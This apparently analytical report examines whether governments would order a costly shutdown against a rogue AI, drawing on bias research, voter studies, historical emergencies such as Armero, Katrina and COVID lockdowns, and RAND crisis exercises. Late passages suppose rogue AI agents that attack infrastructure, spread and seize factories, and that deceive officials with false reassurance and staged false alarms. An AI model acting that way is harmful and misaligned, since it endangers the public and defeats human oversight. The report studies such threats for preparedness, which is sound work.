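That expectation would have some basis. Ritov and Baron compare Sabin's polio vaccine, which occasionally causes polio, with Salk's, which sometimes fails to prevent it. Sabin's is safer overall, but when they wrote, courts had held its producer liable for the cases it caused, while nobody had sued the producer of Salk's. They also describe an argument against seeding a hurricane's clouds to weaken the storm. Seeding would have reduced the total damage, but some of the remaining damage would have fallen on different people,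 and officials would have been responsible for it. An AI shutdown would raise the same problem, because the patients who died in a blackout might not be the people the AI system would have killed.

### Whether politicians decide differently

Politicians' experience with hard choices may not protect them from these biases. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision problems to serving members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. They concluded that politicians are at least as prone to common errors of choice as the public. The main figures come from *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

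| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the economic plan described as the status quo | 67% | 64% |
| Put more money into a loan programme that had fallen short | 84% | 71% |
| Chose a gamble when the options were framed as gains | 41% | 36% |
| Chose a gamble when the options were framed as losses | 80% | 71% |

The first problem is the most relevant to inaction. The 377 politicians and 4,375 citizens chose between a plan with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and a plan with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers varied which plan they described as current policy. If this label had no effect, about half of all participants would have chosen the plan that had it. But 66% of politicians chose the 5% plan when it was labeled current policy, and only 31% chose it when it was the alternative.

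This is strong evidence that politicians share the public's attachment to the status quo, but weak evidence that their attachment is stronger. The confidence intervals for the two groups overlap. Politicians and citizens gave almost the same answers in Belgium and similar ones in Israel, so most of the gap comes from Canada, where 76% of politicians and 60% of citizens chose the status quo. Only 74 Canadian politicians answered, and more than half of the Canadian sample came from the New Democratic Party, which held a third of the seats.

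The loan problem is harder to interpret. In it, a government has invested $500 million in small businesses and recovered less than it expected. Officials ask for another $100 million and predict that the programme will then recover both the shortfall and the new money. Politicians were clearly keener than citizens to continue, which could mean that they are reluctant to abandon a failing policy, but anyone who believed the officials' prediction also had a good reason to continue. If past losses were driving the politicians' choice, one would expect a larger shortfall to make them more willing to continue. They were slightly less willing, although the difference was within the margin of error.

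The gambling problem is closest to a shutdown decision. It is a version of a puzzle about a disease outbreak, in which one programme has a certain result and the other might save everyone or no one. Among 154 politicians, describing the same results as deaths instead of lives saved nearly doubled the share who chose the risky programme.

A leader deciding on a shutdown would probably hear both options described as losses. The shutdown will certainly kill some people, while waiting may kill none or a great many. If politicians respond as they did in the experiment, many will prefer to wait. Advisers could reduce this effect by also describing the options in terms of lives saved. Making the shutdown less harmful should help too, but the experiment can't show by how much, because both programmes in the standard puzzle save the same number of people on average.

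Some participants received versions that emphasised public accountability. In the loan problem, for example, an election was a month away and reporters were asking how the politician would vote. The emphasis made little difference. Politicians chose the status quo 65% of the time under high accountability and 70% under low accountability, and the intervals overlapped. The result counts slightly against the idea that fear of blame produces inertia, but the scenarios were hypothetical and put no one's career at risk.

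None of these politicians was making a real decision or had the advisers a head of government would have in an emergency. The experiments show that elected office alone doesn't remove ordinary biases, but we can't predict from them how a particular prime minister, who may differ from most participants, would respond to a warning about a rogue AI.

### What voters reward

Election results are better evidence about the penalties and rewards that politicians face. The standard account is that voters reward governments for helping after a disaster but not for preventing one. It rests largely on *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). Healy and Malhotra combined records of disaster damage, federal spending and votes in US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with spending on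 disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, after allowing for lasting differences between counties, national conditions in each election and the party's previous vote in the county.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief spending. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points. They estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. They found no significant effect for preparedness spending, and their estimates were precise enough to reject the possibility that voters rewarded it as much as relief.

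Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The $15 figure depends on assumptions about interest and how quickly the protection wears out, and a new project might prevent less damage per dollar than the average past one. The federal government spent an average of only $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

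This is a problem for Gruetzemacher's proposal even before a shutdown is considered. Food reserves and backup power are preparedness spending, and voters may not see the benefits for decades. If voters don't reward governments for this spending, a leader may face a more damaging shutdown because previous leaders had little to gain from making it less damaging.

The findings are much weaker evidence of whether voters would punish a leader for ordering a shutdown, because a shutdown could cause blackouts and strengthening a levee does not. Relief payments to individuals won votes, but collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not. Voters may therefore have been responding to money they received rather than preferring a government that waits until disaster strikes.

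Healy and Malhotra tried to work out why preparedness spending won no votes. They found no sign that voters ignored it because projects took too long, since projects finished within one presidential term did no better. Larger projects did no better either. The researchers could not measure media coverage, so they could not test whether voters had never heard about the spending.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, think ignorance is a plausible explanation. In large national surveys, they found that most Americans supported more spending on prevention, even when it meant higher taxes or less money for other programmes. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for it. Support persisted after they read arguments for putting relief first, and some brought up prevention before the survey had mentioned it.

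People may be more generous in a survey than in a polling booth, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at ballot measures, on which citizens vote directly. Measures to fund or support disaster prevention were just as likely to pass as other measures. But voters can read on the ballot exactly what they are deciding, whereas in a presidential election they would have to learn about a flood-control project themselves and weigh it alongside many other issues. Voters may therefore like prevention when they notice it but rarely notice it, which could explain both sets of findings.

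Politicians may also misread the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research finding that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A mistaken belief can affect a leader's decision as much as a correct one, so telling politicians what voters think might help at very little cost, at least with spending on resilience.

The elections after Hurricane Katrina suggest that voters also punish a failure to act when they can see it. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief after the storm struck in 2005, but the president's party lost heavily in the next two elections. Healy and Malhotra point out that most of the news coverage concerned the government's poor initial response. Many other issues affected those elections, so the results don't show how many votes that response lost, but they are a reason not to assume that governments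 can fail to act without losing support.

Interest in preparing for hurricanes did not last after Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern, though the question was somewhat different. If an AI incident creates public support for resilience, governments may have only a year or two to use it.

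### Support for drastic measures

The COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020 resemble an AI shutdown more than levees do, because governments knowingly imposed severe hardship on their own populations to prevent something worse. Voters initially approved. *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) used an online survey of about 1,000 people per country that happened to be running in Western Europe that March. Seven countries began national lockdowns during the survey, so the researchers could compare people who answered just before a lockdown with those who answered just after.

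Support for the party of the prime minister or president was about 4 percentage points higher after the lockdown. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy each rose by about 3% of the scale. The two groups of respondents were similar in age, education and political outlook, and the results held when the researchers left out any one of the seven countries. They found no comparable effect from closing schools or workplaces, and no significant effect from announcing a lockdown before it began.

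Bol and colleagues conclude that people understood that lockdowns were necessary and rewarded the governments that imposed them. They call this a judgement of past performance, but most respondents couldn't yet have known whether the policy had worked, because the survey ended three weeks after the first of the seven lockdowns and less than two weeks after the British and Dutch ones. People seem more likely to have approved of the decision itself than of its results. The researchers found little evidence that the growing epidemic alone had increased support for leaders, but a lockdown might still have rallied people by making the emergency feel real.

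Either way, the study shows that voters do not always punish leaders who impose large costs. A leader may even gain support before anyone can tell whether the measure has worked. School and workplace closures brought leaders no such gain, so smaller precautions, such as isolating a few networks, might also win them little credit.

This may not hold before any harm is visible. The virus had already reached Europe when these lockdowns began, and people had seen China and other affected countries adopt similar measures. A government that shut down its power grid because of a spreading AI system might have no visible victims and no foreign example to cite. A country that locked down before its first case would be a closer comparison, but the survey contains none. Lockdowns also left the electricity on, so support measured within days of their start doesn't show how people would feel after a week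 without power or water.

The lockdowns also responded to a threat that everyone could later confirm. *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995) reports an experiment suggesting that a false alarm might look very different afterwards. In one scenario, a manager could change a production process or leave it alone. People thought making the change was better than doing nothing when the manager did not know how it would turn out, but worse once the manager learned that leaving the process alone would have produced an even better result.

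A leader could therefore expect harsh judgement for a needless shutdown and little gratitude for a necessary one. A factory decision is very different from a national emergency, but the experiment suggests that preserving logs and an isolated copy of the system, if investigators can do so safely, would be an inexpensive way to help a government prove afterwards that a shutdown had been necessary. If the alarm was false, the same records would at least show why officials had believed it, which might matter to the companies and operators whose cooperation they would need next time.

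## Historical cases: leaders who delayed and leaders who acted

No government has had to order an extreme AI shutdown, but governments have often had to decide whether to disrupt their own people's lives because of a danger that had not fully arrived. In three well-documented cases they waited too long: at Armero in Colombia before a volcanic eruption in 1985, in New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and in England as COVID-19 spread in March 2020. In two others they took drastic action: on the island of Guadeloupe in 1976, where the feared eruption never came, and in American airspace on 11 September 2001. The low-cost measures did not generally come sooner than the high-cost ones, contrary to what we would expect if cost were the main thing that holds leaders back.

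### Two volcanoes

La Soufrière is a volcano above Basse-Terre, the capital of Guadeloupe, a French territory in the Caribbean. After a year of increasing earthquakes, it began to blast out steam and ash on 8 July 1976. French scientists disagreed loudly and publicly about what would happen next. Robert Brousse and Claude Allègre feared that magma was rising and would cause a major eruption. Haroun Tazieff, then France's most famous volcanologist, insisted that the explosions were only steam. The scientists had no agreed probability to give the authorities. On 15 August the prefect, who represented the French state on the island and took command under the national disaster plan, ordered more than 70,000 people to leave their homes.

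The evacuation lasted until the start of December. No major eruption came, and the volcano killed nobody. An often-quoted estimate puts the cost at about 60% of the island's annual output. The prefect had accepted that cost within about five weeks of the first explosion, while experts still disagreed about the evidence. The 1902 eruption of Mont Pelée on neighbouring Martinique probably influenced him. It killed about 28,000 people, mostly in a town that the authorities had not evacuated, and anyone governing a French Caribbean island would have known about it. The person who lost his post that autumn was Tazieff, even though he had been right about the steam.

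Ending the evacuation was harder than ordering it, because no instrument could prove that the volcano was safe. The order stood until November, when an international panel of scientists met and judged that the danger had receded. Gruetzemacher's condition for ending an AI shutdown is verification that the threat is gone, which could leave a government similarly unable to lift its order. The people of Basse-Terre could at least wait on the other half of the island, which still had open shops and electricity.

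Nine years later the opposite happened in Colombia. A fairly small eruption of Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano, melted part of the ice and sent mudflows (lahars) down the river valleys. They buried Armero, a farming town of 29,000 people, and killed more than 20,000. *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (Voight, 1990) concludes that the government "was not willing to bear the economic or political costs" of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Of the inquiries into these five decisions, this one comes closest to Gruetzemacher's claim. But the same abstract also blames imprecise forecasts and a year of delays in planning, and the details suggest that cost mattered less than the quoted sentence implies.

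The warnings were good by the standards of volcanology. In March 1985 John Tomblin, a seismologist with the United Nations disaster relief office, said the activity was typical of the period before a large eruption. He recommended seismographs, a hazard map and an evacuation plan. *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, a chapter of a US National Research Council study, reports that INGEOMINAS, the Colombian geological institute, noted in August that such earthquakes had accompanied large eruptions about 25% of the time. In October the institute estimated a 100% chance of catastrophic lahars if Ruiz erupted, and its map predicted that they would cover all of Armero.

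Together, those figures meant roughly a one-in-four chance that the town would be destroyed. With 22,000 lives at stake, the expected loss was 5,500 lives, or about one for every five people the government would have had to move. The cost-loss rule seems to clearly favor evacuation, but the 25% estimate did not specify when the disaster would happen. Ruiz had been restless for a year and might have stayed restless for several more, so the government would have had to keep the whole town evacuated for an unknown length of time.

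Waiting while being ready to move quickly was a respectable alternative, because a lahar would need time to travel down the valley. On 11 November INGEOMINAS maintained that Armero could evacuate safely in two hours, according to Voight's Spanish-language chronology, *Cuenta regresiva a la catástrofe*. The fatal eruption began at 9:08 p.m. on 13 November, and the mud arrived at around 11 p.m. The town had about two hours, so waiting could have worked if someone had sounded the alarm as soon as the eruption began.

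The regional emergency committee began meeting at 5 p.m. in Ibagué, the state capital, after ash began to fall. It identified Armero as a town that should prepare to evacuate and told the police to alert their stations. The Red Cross reportedly ordered an evacuation by radio at about 7:30 p.m. and left local officials to carry it out. The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) found no reports of a systematic effort to warn residents. A thunderstorm had knocked out the electricity on and off all evening, and when the regional civil defence director tried to radio Armero at about 9:45 p.m., he couldn't get through. According to some accounts, the mud swept the mayor away while he was saying on his ham radio that he did not think there was much danger.

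By then evacuating would have taken little effort. Many residents could have reached high ground on foot in under half an hour, and a false alarm would have meant a wet night on a hill. The National Research Council estimates that officials had up to an hour and three-quarters to sound a general alert, but adds that before anyone had seen the mudflows, an order to go out into the dark and rain for a vague reason would not have worked. Residents had also heard reassurance from the radio and the parish priest. In *Psicologia social de las alertas publicas efectivas de desastres*, a review of research on public warnings, Mileti explains that people have trouble believing a warning when they receive contradictory messages. The mayor, who had been told to expect mud, reportedly pictured it moving slowly.

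Much of what was missing would have cost little. In June, UNESCO, the United Nations science agency, offered Colombia a team of volcanologists and instruments, but the letter was lost in the bureaucracy for almost two months. Two groups were recording earthquakes on the mountain but did not pool their data. American agencies spent weeks negotiating over seismographs that would have cost $40,000, or $10,000 for a reduced version, then called off the trip because of violence after a guerrilla attack on the Palace of Justice in Bogotá. Mayors were due to meet on 15 November to improve their evacuation plans, but the volcano erupted two days earlier.

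Fear of alarming people did matter. Government officials criticised the first hazard map as too alarmist, and members of Congress complained that the geologists and the civil defence agency might frighten the public. The investigators found no sign that they had frightened anyone. But local leaders did not always resist evacuation. On 17 September Armero's mayor asked for one because a landslide had dammed the river above the town. INGEOMINAS replied that the dam was unlikely to break under normal conditions and later recommended draining the lake. The mayor's request failed because the experts doubted the threat, and Voight does not suggest that cost was a factor.

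### Whether Guadeloupe made Colombia hesitate

The embarrassing evacuation in Guadeloupe in 1976 may have taught officials to fear false alarms and so contributed to the deaths at Armero. The dates and Voight's verdict are consistent with this link, but proving it would require more direct evidence, such as a minute, a letter or an interview in which a Colombian decision-maker gave Guadeloupe as a reason to wait.

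The National Research Council's study offers a simpler explanation. Ruiz had done little since 1845, and few Colombians thought of volcanoes as a danger. A 1985 civil defence booklet told the public how to deal with about a dozen hazards but left out volcanoes. Officials with so little interest in their own volcanoes are unlikely to have studied a French one closely. Visiting scientists were the most likely to have told Colombian officials about Guadeloupe, but one of them, Tomblin, who had worked on eastern Caribbean volcanoes in the 1970s, urged Colombia from the start to prepare. Guadeloupe may still have influenced the officials, but the argument for this rests on the similarity between the two cases, and politicians can fear a false alarm without knowing of an earlier one.

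Later events at Ruiz are better evidence. According to Eos, an earth science magazine, Colombia had no institution in charge of volcanoes in 1985. By 1989 it had monitoring stations and daily bulletins. When the volcano became active again that year, the geological survey told local people that an eruption was imminent and they needed to evacuate. Ruiz erupted and nobody died. Evacuating had not become noticeably cheaper in four years, but detection had improved, responsibility was clearer, and people already knew that lahars kill. The deaths at Armero had also made inaction much riskier for politicians' careers, so better institutions alone can't explain the different outcome.

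### New Orleans: leaders who believed the warning

Before Hurricane Katrina, leaders delayed ordering people out of New Orleans even though they believed the storm was dangerous. On Saturday 27 August 2005, Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, said on television that the storm surge could bring 15 to 20 feet of water into the city and that people there would not survive it. The mayor, Ray Nagin, told reporters that day that this was "the real deal". Neither ordered a mandatory evacuation until Sunday morning. *A Failure of Initiative*, a US House select committee's report, found that they had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall and gave the order 19 hours before it, a delay of 37 hours.

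The governor and the mayor both had the authority to order an evacuation, the governor under state law and the mayor under an executive order that extended the power to local governments. They also had a plan, which acknowledged that about 100,000 residents had no transport of their own and promised to provide it. But the buses the city sent took people only as far as the Superdome, a sports stadium. More than a million people left the region by car, which the committee considered a great success, but over 70,000 stayed in the city. Hundreds of people drowned or died in their homes.

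Money is a plausible reason for the delay. The committee cites news reports that on Saturday afternoon Nagin was still consulting city lawyers about whether the city could be liable for businesses' lost revenue if their customers had to leave. Brinkley, a historian whose book on the storm is highly critical of the mayor, writes that Nagin feared lawsuits from hotel owners, who were central to a $5 billion tourist trade, and "stalled". The eventual order exempted tourists in hotels, according to MCEER's *Hurricane Katrina*, a study of the city's hospitals. The exemption fits a worry about hotels, although by Sunday many visitors may have had no way to leave.

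Still, the reports show only that Nagin asked the question, not that he would have acted on Saturday if the lawyers had reassured him. The cost he asked about was also what the city itself might have to pay, rather than the total harm an evacuation would do. Better food stocks or generators would not have reduced that cost, but a law protecting the city from such claims might have removed it at no expense.

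Plaquemines Parish, next to New Orleans, offers the closest comparison. Its president ordered a mandatory evacuation on television at 9 a.m. on Saturday, 26 hours before Nagin did. Sheriff's deputies turned off traffic lights to speed the cars out, and on Sunday they went from door to door. The sheriff put the evacuation rate at 97 to 98% and the deaths at three. Plaquemines faced the same storm with much the same information, so something else must explain why its president acted earlier. The parish had no comparable hotel trade, which supports the explanation that cost delayed Nagin's order. But the state's plan also called for the parishes nearest the coast to leave first, so the parish president was partly following a schedule.

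Jefferson Parish, the other large part of greater New Orleans, never ordered a general mandatory evacuation. Its president said he lacked the "resources to enforce" one, which may have been an excuse. The committee points out that no other parish raised this difficulty and that no one asked the state or federal government for help. Officials in all three affected states agreed that they wouldn't drag people from their homes even under a mandatory order. Blanco argued that the word "mandatory" therefore added nothing. The committee disagreed, because officials who use the word convey urgency and warn people that nobody will be able to rescue them. Some evidence from that Saturday supports the committee's view. In an extract from Brinkley's book published as NPR's *Chapter Two* (2006), a man named Richmond recalls that nobody was taking the storm seriously because the mayor's warning was "so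 soft". He spent the night going from bar to bar telling people to leave.

Shortly before Hurricane Katrina, critics had attacked Alabama's officials for evacuations that turned out to be unnecessary. The officials responded by encouraging counties to draw smaller evacuation zones and by practising how to open both sides of a highway to outbound traffic more quickly. When Katrina approached, Governor Bob Riley thought the local plan too modest and persuaded everyone in the room to expand it. Criticism for a false alarm therefore does not have to make leaders timid. In Alabama it led officials to target evacuations more precisely, which reduces the harm done by an unnecessary one.

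### England: two delays in one year

England's first lockdown came late for different reasons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* (November 2025) describes governments that did not grasp how near the danger was. There were too few tests to show how far the virus had spread, the health department gave misleading assurances, and many in government believed that Britain was well prepared for a pandemic. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that the inquiry called February "a lost month". The prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no meetings of the emergency committee, COBR, that month, and government activity slowed during the school half-term holiday.

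On 4 March 2020 COBR received a paper on possible measures, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later released as *Potential impact of behavioural and social interventions on an epidemic of Covid-19* (2023). By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. The inquiry concludes that the government should have ordered the lockdown a week earlier.

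Ministers had the authority to impose restrictions under public health legislation from 1984, but they had no plan for a lockdown. In a statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, called the lockdown decision remarkable because all four governments in the United Kingdom had failed to anticipate or plan for it. None of them had a strategy for ending the lockdown either. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports the inquiry's finding that by the time anyone first considered a mandatory lockdown, it was already too late to avoid one. Until then, ministers could hardly have weighed the cost of a lockdown, because nobody had put the option forward.

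The burden of restrictions did matter in another way. On 9 March England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, warned that people would tire of restrictions if the government imposed them too early, which implied saving the public's patience for the peak. The inquiry reasoned instead that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if milder restrictions had come sooner, while cases were few. Waiting to avoid an expensive lockdown may therefore have made it unavoidable. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* mentions social distancing and the isolation of households with symptoms as earlier steps that could have been enough.

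The inquiry's best-known estimate is that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by about 23,000, or 48%. The estimate comes from a model built by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that two prominent critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, say the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. They are right that nobody observed this reduction, but any estimate of what an earlier lockdown would have done has to come from a model. The summary would have been better with a range around the figure.

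UnHerd (2025) goes further and calls the estimate "simply not credible", citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID deaths by just over 3% on average. But an average over many places and dates is a poor guide to the effect of acting one week earlier in a fast-growing epidemic. Infections in Britain were doubling about every three or four days in mid-March. At that rate, they would grow about fourfold in a week, and starting a week earlier would have prevented roughly three-quarters of the deaths. A reduction of 48% corresponds to a single doubling in the week, which is what one would expect if the advice of 16 March had slowed the virus considerably without stopping it.

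The statistician Simon Wood raised a more serious challenge, estimating that infections peaked around 19 to 21 March, before the lockdown began. If so, people had already changed their behaviour enough to halt the growth, and the legal order deserves less of the credit. An article in The Independent replies that halting growth does not end an epidemic. If infections had stayed at Wood's peak, about 2,000 people a day would have caught a fatal infection, and Wood's own results put the fastest decline around 24 to 26 March, just after the lockdown began. The dispute is over how much the order added to what people were doing voluntarily. It considerably affects the figure of 23,000, but it does little to show that the whole response came at the right time, because the voluntary measures could have started earlier too.

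England then delayed again, for about five weeks instead of one. This delay is more revealing because most of the doubt and lack of planning of March had gone. By September 2020 the government had tests, a legal framework, the experience of one lockdown and knowledge of what the virus could do. The inquiry found that a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened the second national lockdown or avoided it entirely. Ministers chose weak restrictions despite warnings and did not order the lockdown until 5 November. Welsh ministers received advice on 5 October that they needed further restrictions, and began a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October.

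The best explanation for the autumn delay is that ministers now knew how much a lockdown hurt and didn't want another, although voters had rewarded leaders for the first. This explanation does not appear explicitly in the inquiry's summary, and some ministers may have sincerely believed that milder measures would work. But the episode is evidence against the idea that better information and a rehearsed plan are enough by themselves. Scotland's government, by contrast, had a smaller measure available and used it early. It quickly imposed strict restrictions in particular areas that autumn and avoided a nationwide lockdown.

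### Clearing the sky in a morning

On 11 September 2001, the decision to land every aircraft in the United States took minutes. Hijackers flew a plane into the World Trade Center in New York at 8:46 a.m. and another at 9:03. At about 9:25, the command centre of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped all take-offs nationwide. After the centre learned at 9:42 that a plane had hit the Pentagon, its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, on his first day in the job, ordered all aircraft to land at the nearest airport. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, called the order unprecedented. Controllers guided about 4,500 aircraft to the ground without an accident, and commercial flights began to return only on 13 September.

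Almost every condition favoured action. The attacks were on television, so nobody could doubt that the threat was real. Controllers already used ground stops for bad weather, so the first step was familiar, though on a larger scale. Sliney did not need permission. The transportation secretary, Norman Mineta, later testified that he had given the same order, but the FAA did not wait to settle whose decision it was. The measure was expensive, and Congress soon gave the airlines $5 billion in compensation and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, partly for losses caused by passengers' fear of flying. But it put few lives at risk, because the planes all had to land that day anyway.

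The same agency handled a different decision badly that morning. By 9:49 FAA managers knew that hijackers had control of a fourth plane, United 93, and the command centre asked headquarters whether to request military aircraft. In the Commission's transcript, the official at headquarters doesn't know, and the command centre answers that somebody will have to decide, probably in the next ten minutes. The plane crashed at 10:03, after its passengers fought back, and the military first heard about the flight at 10:07. The people involved in the two decisions had the same information and believed the same threat, so this comparison isolates the effect of divided authority better than any other in these five cases. The command centre could order planes to land on its own authority, but a request for fighters had to go up through headquarters and across to the military.

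Sliney's order may not have stopped a single attack, since no one has established that there was a fifth hijacking. Judged only by what it prevented, it could belong with the Guadeloupe evacuation as a vast and costly measure against something that didn't come. But few people have blamed the FAA for it. The public had seen a real threat and accepted a precaution against further attacks. A government that shut down networks before the public had seen an AI attack would be closer to the position of Guadeloupe's prefect.

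### What held them back

Armero and England each involved two decisions with different obstacles, so they take two rows each.

| Decision | Cost or blame | Doubt about the threat | Authority | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guadeloupe, 1976 (acted) | Very high, but accepted | High; experts split | One prefect | National disaster plan |
| Armero, early evacuation | Probably the main obstacle | High | Spread over several bodies | Unfinished |
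| Armero, last hours | Very low | High in the town | Left to local officials | No reliable way to raise the alarm |
| New Orleans, 2005 | Probably the main obstacle | Low | Clear | On paper, mostly unused |
| England, March 2020 | Some effect | High until mid-March | Clear | None for a lockdown |
| England, autumn 2020 | Probably the main obstacle | Lower | Clear | Experience from spring |
| US airspace, 2001 (acted) | High in money, low in lives | Very low | One manager | Familiar ground stops |

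The size of the cost does not distinguish leaders who acted from those who waited. The prefect of Guadeloupe acted at a higher cost, relative to the size of the economy, than Nagin would have faced, and on worse evidence. In Armero's last hours, leaders did not take even the least costly action of all. That case alone contradicts a strict version of Gruetzemacher's claim, in which leaders act once a measure's cost is low enough.

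The cases better support a narrower claim, that cost seems to matter most once the other obstacles are gone. In New Orleans and in England's second autumn, leaders who mostly accepted the danger and had the power to act still waited, and cost or blame is the most natural explanation. If so, a government with poor detection and no plan would gain little from resilience at first. It would gain more after fixing those problems, when the measure's cost was the main remaining objection.

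The two governments that acted each had one official who could decide alone. New Orleans had one too, which shows that clear authority isn't enough, though the request for fighters suggests it may still be necessary for speed. The two governments that acted also had a vivid example of what they were trying to prevent, one from 1902 and the other from less than an hour before. For a first AI emergency, the only preparation that might supply such an example is a realistic exercise.

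### Why five famous cases can mislead

Inquiries are held after disasters, not after officials ignore a warning and nothing happens, so the record is full of delays that ended badly and leaves out those that ended well. On the geologists' own figure, about three in four episodes like the one at Ruiz would pass without a large eruption, and officials who waited in those cases spared their towns a great deal of disruption. Whether waiting is wise depends on how often it turns out well and how bad the result is when it doesn't, so a reader who knows only about Armero will be too quick to conclude that it is foolish.

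Unnecessary measures are also forgotten unless they are enormous. Three days after the lahars, Colombia's communications minister announced on national radio and television that Ruiz had erupted again and warned people along the rivers to evacuate. The Los Angeles Times' *False Alarm Spurs Fear of New Eruption* reported that there had been no new eruption. Few accounts of the disaster dwell on this false alarm. Smaller successes are forgotten in the same way. Mileti's review cites an estimate that the United States averages one evacuation a day, for floods, chemical spills and the like. Officials evidently order disruptive measures all the time without agonising over them. Hesitation may be typical only of rare, very expensive decisions, though an extreme shutdown would be one of these.

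Hindsight distorts the surviving cases, because people who know how a story ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was. The destruction of Armero was harder to foresee than it now looks. Geologists who climbed to the summit on 12 November to collect gas samples saw no clear sign of an imminent explosion. Earthquakes that month were only slightly above their usual level, whereas they had risen sharply before the smaller eruption in September. Statements made before the outcome are the best protection against this bias. The evidence is therefore strongest for New Orleans among the three delays, because its leaders predicted the flood on the record. It is weaker for England in March 2020, because the inquiry had infection figures for that month that ministers lacked at the time.

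Unlike the threats in these cases, a rogue AI could deliberately try to defeat the response. At Armero, a storm happened to cut off the radio, and the priest who told people to stay calm meant well. A rogue AI could block messages and send false reassurance on purpose, timing both to do the most harm. It might also imitate a false alarm or two beforehand so that officials learned to distrust their own detectors. A late decision about a volcano is dangerous because time is short, and an adversary could add to that danger by keeping officials from realizing they are late.

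Evacuations also differ from shutdowns in that they move people away from a danger without reducing it. An official who waits for a better forecast does not make the hurricane stronger. A lockdown acts on the threat itself, so delaying it lets the threat grow. In that respect, England in 2020 is the closest of the five cases to a spreading AI system. Its government had clear legal powers and expert advice, but still acted too late twice that year.

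## Simulated crises: what officials did when facing a rogue AI

Officials have practised responding to a rogue AI in crisis exercises, in which people play members of a government, receive reports of an imaginary emergency and discuss what to do. The most relevant exercises come from the RAND Corporation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises about an imaginary attack on the United States by AI agents. They used "The Day After", a format RAND has long used. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six runs in 1995 about a conflict with Iran.

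### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser. The players discussed courses of action that their fictional staffs had prepared, then recommended a response to the president.

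In the first of two turns, a huge cyberattack hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks came in from around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents, whose goals were unknown, were spreading through computers worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

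| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials. Eleven of them were in the fourth run and one was in the third. Most of the results therefore describe how policy analysts think officials should behave. The findings that came up in all four runs are the most useful, because one of those runs was made up entirely of officials.

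### Players who wanted a shutdown but doubted they could order one

In every run, the players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and to cut critical infrastructure off from attack, but doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. Their doubts fit the conclusion of Colgan and colleagues that US officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI.

The players wanted to know which computer-controlled machines were in use in the country, which were the most dangerous, and how to switch off only those. They asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, but there was none, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Any shutdown would also need the help of the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. Some players wanted physical off switches because a compromised machine might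 ignore a remote command. But in two runs, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

The design of the exercise made players likely to report missing plans, so their reports are weaker evidence than they seem that missing plans are the main obstacle. The exercise's stated purpose was to learn which capabilities and plans players wished they had, and people asked what they lack will usually name something. The scenario also had the government considering a shutdown of digital systems in the first turn, so the players didn't have to come up with the idea. The exercises show that experienced people could name serious gaps within two hours, but not that those gaps would delay a leader more than concern about the harm a shutdown would do.

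The players expected their emergency measures to have large social and economic side effects, asked for estimates of them, and wanted shutdown plans that would avoid catastrophe for the population. Smith and colleagues report no case in which players rejected a shutdown because it would do too much damage. Since the players wanted to know more about the damage, an estimate prepared in advance, even a discouraging one, might speed up a decision.

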